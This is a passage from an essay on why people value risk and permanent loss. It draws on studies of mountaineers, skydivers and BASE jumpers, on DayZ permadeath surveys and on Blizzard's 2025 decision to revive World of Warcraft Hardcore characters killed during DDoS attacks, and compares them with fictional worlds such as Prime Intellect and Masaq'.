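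Barlow wrote a questionnaire about motives instead. It covers sensation, emotion regulation (how well people feel they can handle their feelings) and agency (how far they feel in charge of their own lives). He first compared 35 skydivers, 28 mountaineers and 28 people who did low-risk sports such as running or golf. He then repeated the comparison with 100 skydivers, 46 mountaineers and 47 people who did low-risk sports. These are the results for the larger groups.

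| Time the questions covered | Sensation | Emotion regulation | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between outings | Skydivers felt the most need for it | No significant difference in difficulty | No significant difference in lack of it |
| During the sport | Skydivers felt the most | Mountaineers felt the most, then skydivers | Skydivers and mountaineers both felt more than the others |
| Afterwards | Skydivers were the most satisfied | Mountaineers gained the most on a combined scale | (Same combined scale) |

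Barlow, Tim Woodman and Lew Hardy concluded in *Great expectations* (2013) that researchers should stop treating all risk takers as sensation seekers. The mountaineers were much like golfers in sensation seeking, which is less surprising given that a long expedition is mostly cold, tiring and dull.

Barlow found that mountaineers didn't report significantly more trouble with their feelings than other people, or significantly less control over their lives. But they were more inclined to say they ought not to feel the way they did between outings. He concludes that they climb because they expect more control over their lives than they usually have. Caroline fits this description quite well, since she can have anything she asks for and still thinks her life should amount to more. Barlow also groups ocean rowing with mountaineering as a sport of long hardship, so her 186 days at sea would be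 typical of such a person.

The evidence for these high expectations is thin, however. Group membership accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers behind that conclusion. Barlow also had no comparison group who did something long, hard and safe, such as walking the length of a country, so we can't tell whether mountaineers got their sense of control from the danger or from weeks of difficult effort. Philosophers disagree on this same point when they debate the value of danger.

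Ewert, Gilbertson and colleagues surveyed 801 climbers, kayakers and canoeists over six years and found that they had social motives as well as motives of sensation seeking and self-image. The social motives best predicted a person's sex, experience and choice of activity. A Death Jockey who performs for a crowd of friends may therefore get something from the sport that has little to do with dying.

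Nobody in these studies had much experience by Caroline's standards. Barlow's most experienced group, the mountaineers in his first comparison, had been climbing for an average of 18 years, and his skydivers had been jumping for between four and five years.

### Athletes who say they don't want risk

Brymer (2010), in *Risk taking in Extreme Sports*, doubts that extreme athletes are looking for risk at all. He interviewed ten men and five women, all aged 30 or over, in sports where a badly handled mistake would most likely kill them. Some climbed without ropes, some kayaked over waterfalls, and some went BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs, bridges and buildings). He also studied athletes' books and videos. His one guiding question in the interviews was what the experience was like, and he didn't bring up risk himself.

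Several of the athletes mentioned adrenaline, usually to deny that they wanted it. A mountaineer said he felt safer in the Himalaya than on the road. A kayaker saw a waterfall in North Wales when he was young, decided he wasn't ready, and came back ten years later. A climber described his state of mind as heightened relaxation. But one BASE jumper in his early seventies remembered an adrenaline rush from early in his career. It gave him tunnel vision, he forgot his training, and he estimated that he hit the ground at about fifty miles an hour.

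Brymer supports them with death rates of 1 in 4,000 for British climbers, 1 in 500 for motorcyclists, and 1 in 2,317 for BASE jumps in Norway, the last from a study of 20,850 jumps over eleven years. But the first two figures presumably count people over a year, while the third counts single jumps. At the Norwegian rate, somebody who jumped every week would have about a 2.2 per cent chance of dying in a year, or 1 in 45, and about a 20 per cent chance within ten years. That is far more dangerous than riding a motorcycle. Each jump is also about four times as dangerous as the 1 in 10,000 risk at which Hub ought to start arguing with a Disposable.

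The interviews have a similar bias. Brymer could speak only to survivors, and he chose people who were willing to reflect on what they did. They believed the sport weeded out those without enough discipline, which is close to what Lyng's skydivers believed about their dead friends. The interviews could not include careful jumpers killed by chance, such as by a gust of wind, who might have described the sport differently.

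Still, these athletes work hard to make their sports safer, and they back out when conditions are bad. That suggests most of them would be glad of a backup, though Brymer didn't ask. If so, Feli Vitrouv and the other Disposables would be unusual even among extreme athletes.

People who do dangerous sports might accept a backup for sensible reasons and then find that the sport had lost something. An extreme skier told Brymer to imagine somebody shooting a basketball player for every missed basket. A BASE jumper said that getting things right 99.5 per cent of the time still leaves a person hurt or dead. These athletes don't want to die, but the thought of dying makes them careful about tasks such as packing a parachute. It may also help produce the clear, calm concentration they enjoy, which a backup could then weaken.

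### Losing a character for good

Video games can make a loss permanent without physically endangering anyone. In most games, a character who dies comes back almost at once. *DayZ*, an online game set after a zombie apocalypse, has *permadeath*, so a dead character is gone for good. The player's next character starts with almost nothing and has to search for food, water and weapons, so the player can lose weeks of work to a single bullet.

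*Good Frustrations*, by Allison, Carter and Gibbs, analyses a January 2014 survey of *DayZ* players that 1,704 people in 64 countries completed. Respondents rated how enjoyable they found "the consequential nature of death" on a scale from one (lowest) to five. Five was chosen by 51 per cent, four by 26 per cent, and one or two by 9 per cent. Most of those who chose one still called permanent death an essential and positive part of the game.

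Players still hated dying. They were frustrated at losing their equipment and having to find it again, though few said they missed the character. One wrote that he usually stopped playing for a couple of weeks after a death. But they liked how the threat of dying affected everything else. They became careful and jumpy, and a remarkably high proportion mentioned adrenaline. Many felt it most when they met a stranger and didn't know whether he would shoot.

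These answers contradict part of what Caroline tells Timothy, that death has to be real and unknown to count. *DayZ* players know they are safe at home and still report racing hearts. A fairly small loss seems to be enough, provided that nobody will reverse it. Lisbeth Klastrup, a game researcher whom Allison and colleagues discuss, similarly argued that in *World of Warcraft* the penalty for dying shapes the player's experience more than the death itself. In the arithmetic of undoable risk, the players' hearts race entirely because of *c*, the loss that remains when nobody really dies.

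The answers also count against the staged deaths on the circuit. *DayZ* players enjoy the possibility of dying while doing everything they can to avoid it. In the building game *Minecraft*, the writer Brendan Keogh resolved to treat one character's death as permanent. He retired the character before it died, but he felt that the rule had changed its whole life. A Death Jockey who knows that she will die in the next twelve hours can't have that experience, because she can no longer avoid death.

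We can't tell from the survey how many people would feel this way. The respondents were 98.4 per cent male and 23 years old on average, and they had all chosen a game famous for permadeath. Suppose that only 20 of every 100 people who try the game like permadeath, and that 16 of those keep playing, along with 5 of the other 80. Then 16 of the 21 remaining players, or 76 per cent, will say they like it. That is almost exactly the proportion who chose four or five in the survey, although in this example most people who tried the game disliked permadeath.

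Players also have a life outside *DayZ*. The man who stopped playing for a couple of weeks after each death presumably still had his job and friends. Prime Intellect's people have no life outside their world, which may be why Caroline cares so much whether anything in it is serious.

Permanent loss also affects how players treat other people. In *Guilt in DayZ*, Carter and Allison observe that killing somebody in an ordinary shooting game is about as wicked as taking a pawn in chess. But one *DayZ* player told them he got a sick feeling in his stomach when he killed someone. An earlier study by Carter, Gibbs and Greg Wadley, based on interviews and online discussions, also found that permadeath created moral dilemmas for players. This fits Caroline's easy friendship with Palmer, since she gets back whatever she loses by being killed.

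Players made one large exception to their approval. They saw no good side to a death caused by a fault in the game, and many felt the same when a distant sniper killed them before they knew he was there. Such deaths taught them nothing and didn't give them a story to tell. *Fear, loss and meaningful play* (Carter and Allison, 2017) goes further, arguing that permadeath is a good experience only when it is meaningful. A meaningful death seems to require some connection to what the player did.

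### Blizzard brings back the dead

In 2025 Blizzard, the company behind *World of Warcraft*, had to decide what to do about deaths with no such connection. It runs Hardcore servers on which a character who dies can never be played there again, though the owner can move the character to an ordinary server and carry on. Blizzard could easily restore any character, since each is only a record on its computers, but it has a strict policy of refusing.

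In March, attackers repeatedly flooded Blizzard's servers with traffic. Players lost their connections during fights, and monsters killed their defenseless characters. The victims included members of OnlyFangs, a guild of well-known streamers. According to MeinMMO's *Blizzard changes rule for WoW Classic Hardcore* (2025), the guild announced that it would end its Hardcore project unless Blizzard got the attacks under control.

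On 25 March, Blizzard agreed to revive characters lost in the attacks. Stone, the game's associate production director, explained in *In Response to the DDoS Attacks* that outsiders had acted with deliberate malice, which set these deaths apart from the many other ways to die in Hardcore. He said that Blizzard might also revive characters after a future "mass event" that it judged inconsistent with the integrity of the game, but entirely at its own discretion. It still would not revive characters who died because of an ordinary lost connection, a slow server or a bug. PCGamesN's *For the first time ever, Blizzard is rolling back WoW Classic hardcore* reported the decision as a first, and PC Gamer's *Blizzard plans to revive WoW Classic Hardcore characters at our sole discretion* called it a huge departure from the norm.

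Blizzard began by reversing deaths from 22, 23 and 24 March. *An Update on Our Response to the DDoS Attacks* says the company also brought back dead characters whose owners had moved them to ordinary servers, and restored them to their earlier state so that players could use them "as though they never died".

Of the first nineteen replies to Stone, thirteen broadly favoured the decision and had about 580 likes between them, while six opposed it and had about 445. In the most popular reply, which had 159 likes, a player complained that death was now permanent unless you were a streamer, and said that attacks were part of the risk of playing Hardcore. One supporter called the decision the correct exception to the rule. Another pointed out that the attacks had killed many ordinary players who happened to be online.

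At least three of the six critics were angry that Blizzard had done nothing for people who lost characters in earlier incidents, and weren't really defending permanent death. In a post called *Blizzard: More Information is Needed*, one player listed attacks on 12, 14, 15 and 18 March and asked for definite criteria. Everybody could see who the streamers were, but few people know that Prime Intellect also has a favourite, Lawrence, whom it allows contracts that nobody else can have.

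The exception seems well chosen. It covers almost exactly the kind of death that *DayZ* players found worthless, but not the deaths that give the game its tension. A careless player gains nothing from it, because carelessness doesn't cause an attack. It works much like the copy that Hub might keep of a Disposable in case the star flared.

Blizzard had trouble applying the exception because it couldn't easily tell why a given character had died, so it relied largely on the time of death. Icy Veins' *Hardcore WoW Players Just Got Their Characters Back After DDoS Attack* reports that Blizzard restored characters lost on the affected server during one later attack. This approach might well have also restored characters who died through a player's mistake in that period, but it didn't help players whose connections failed at other times. Hub, which watches everything on Masaq', would be much better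 at telling a death caused by a flare from one caused by a bad landing.

Hub would also have to resist people who wanted it to widen the exception. Blizzard restored more characters after attacks on 24 April and 3 May, according to Icy Veins' *Classic Hardcore DDoS Resurrections*. When connections failed again on a European server in late July and early August, players filled the forum with names, times of death and requests for revival. In the European thread of Blizzard's *An Update on Our Response to the DDoS Attacks*, they posted replies from support staff. One reply said that Blizzard couldn't restore characters even after an attack, because it couldn't verify the circumstances. Another said that Blizzard never restored characters, whatever the cause, but then said that it might choose to after an attack.

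Before March, players who died in Hardcore knew that asking for their characters back was useless. Now they can't be sure, and the same uncertainty would trouble a Disposable's family if Hub had ever made an exception for somebody else's daughter. It doesn't seem to have made the players less afraid, though. One complained in the European thread that he was now afraid all the time, because a lost connection could kill his character at any moment. Another accepted that his character might have to die but objected to how: "I want to die in battle, not a log on screen!"
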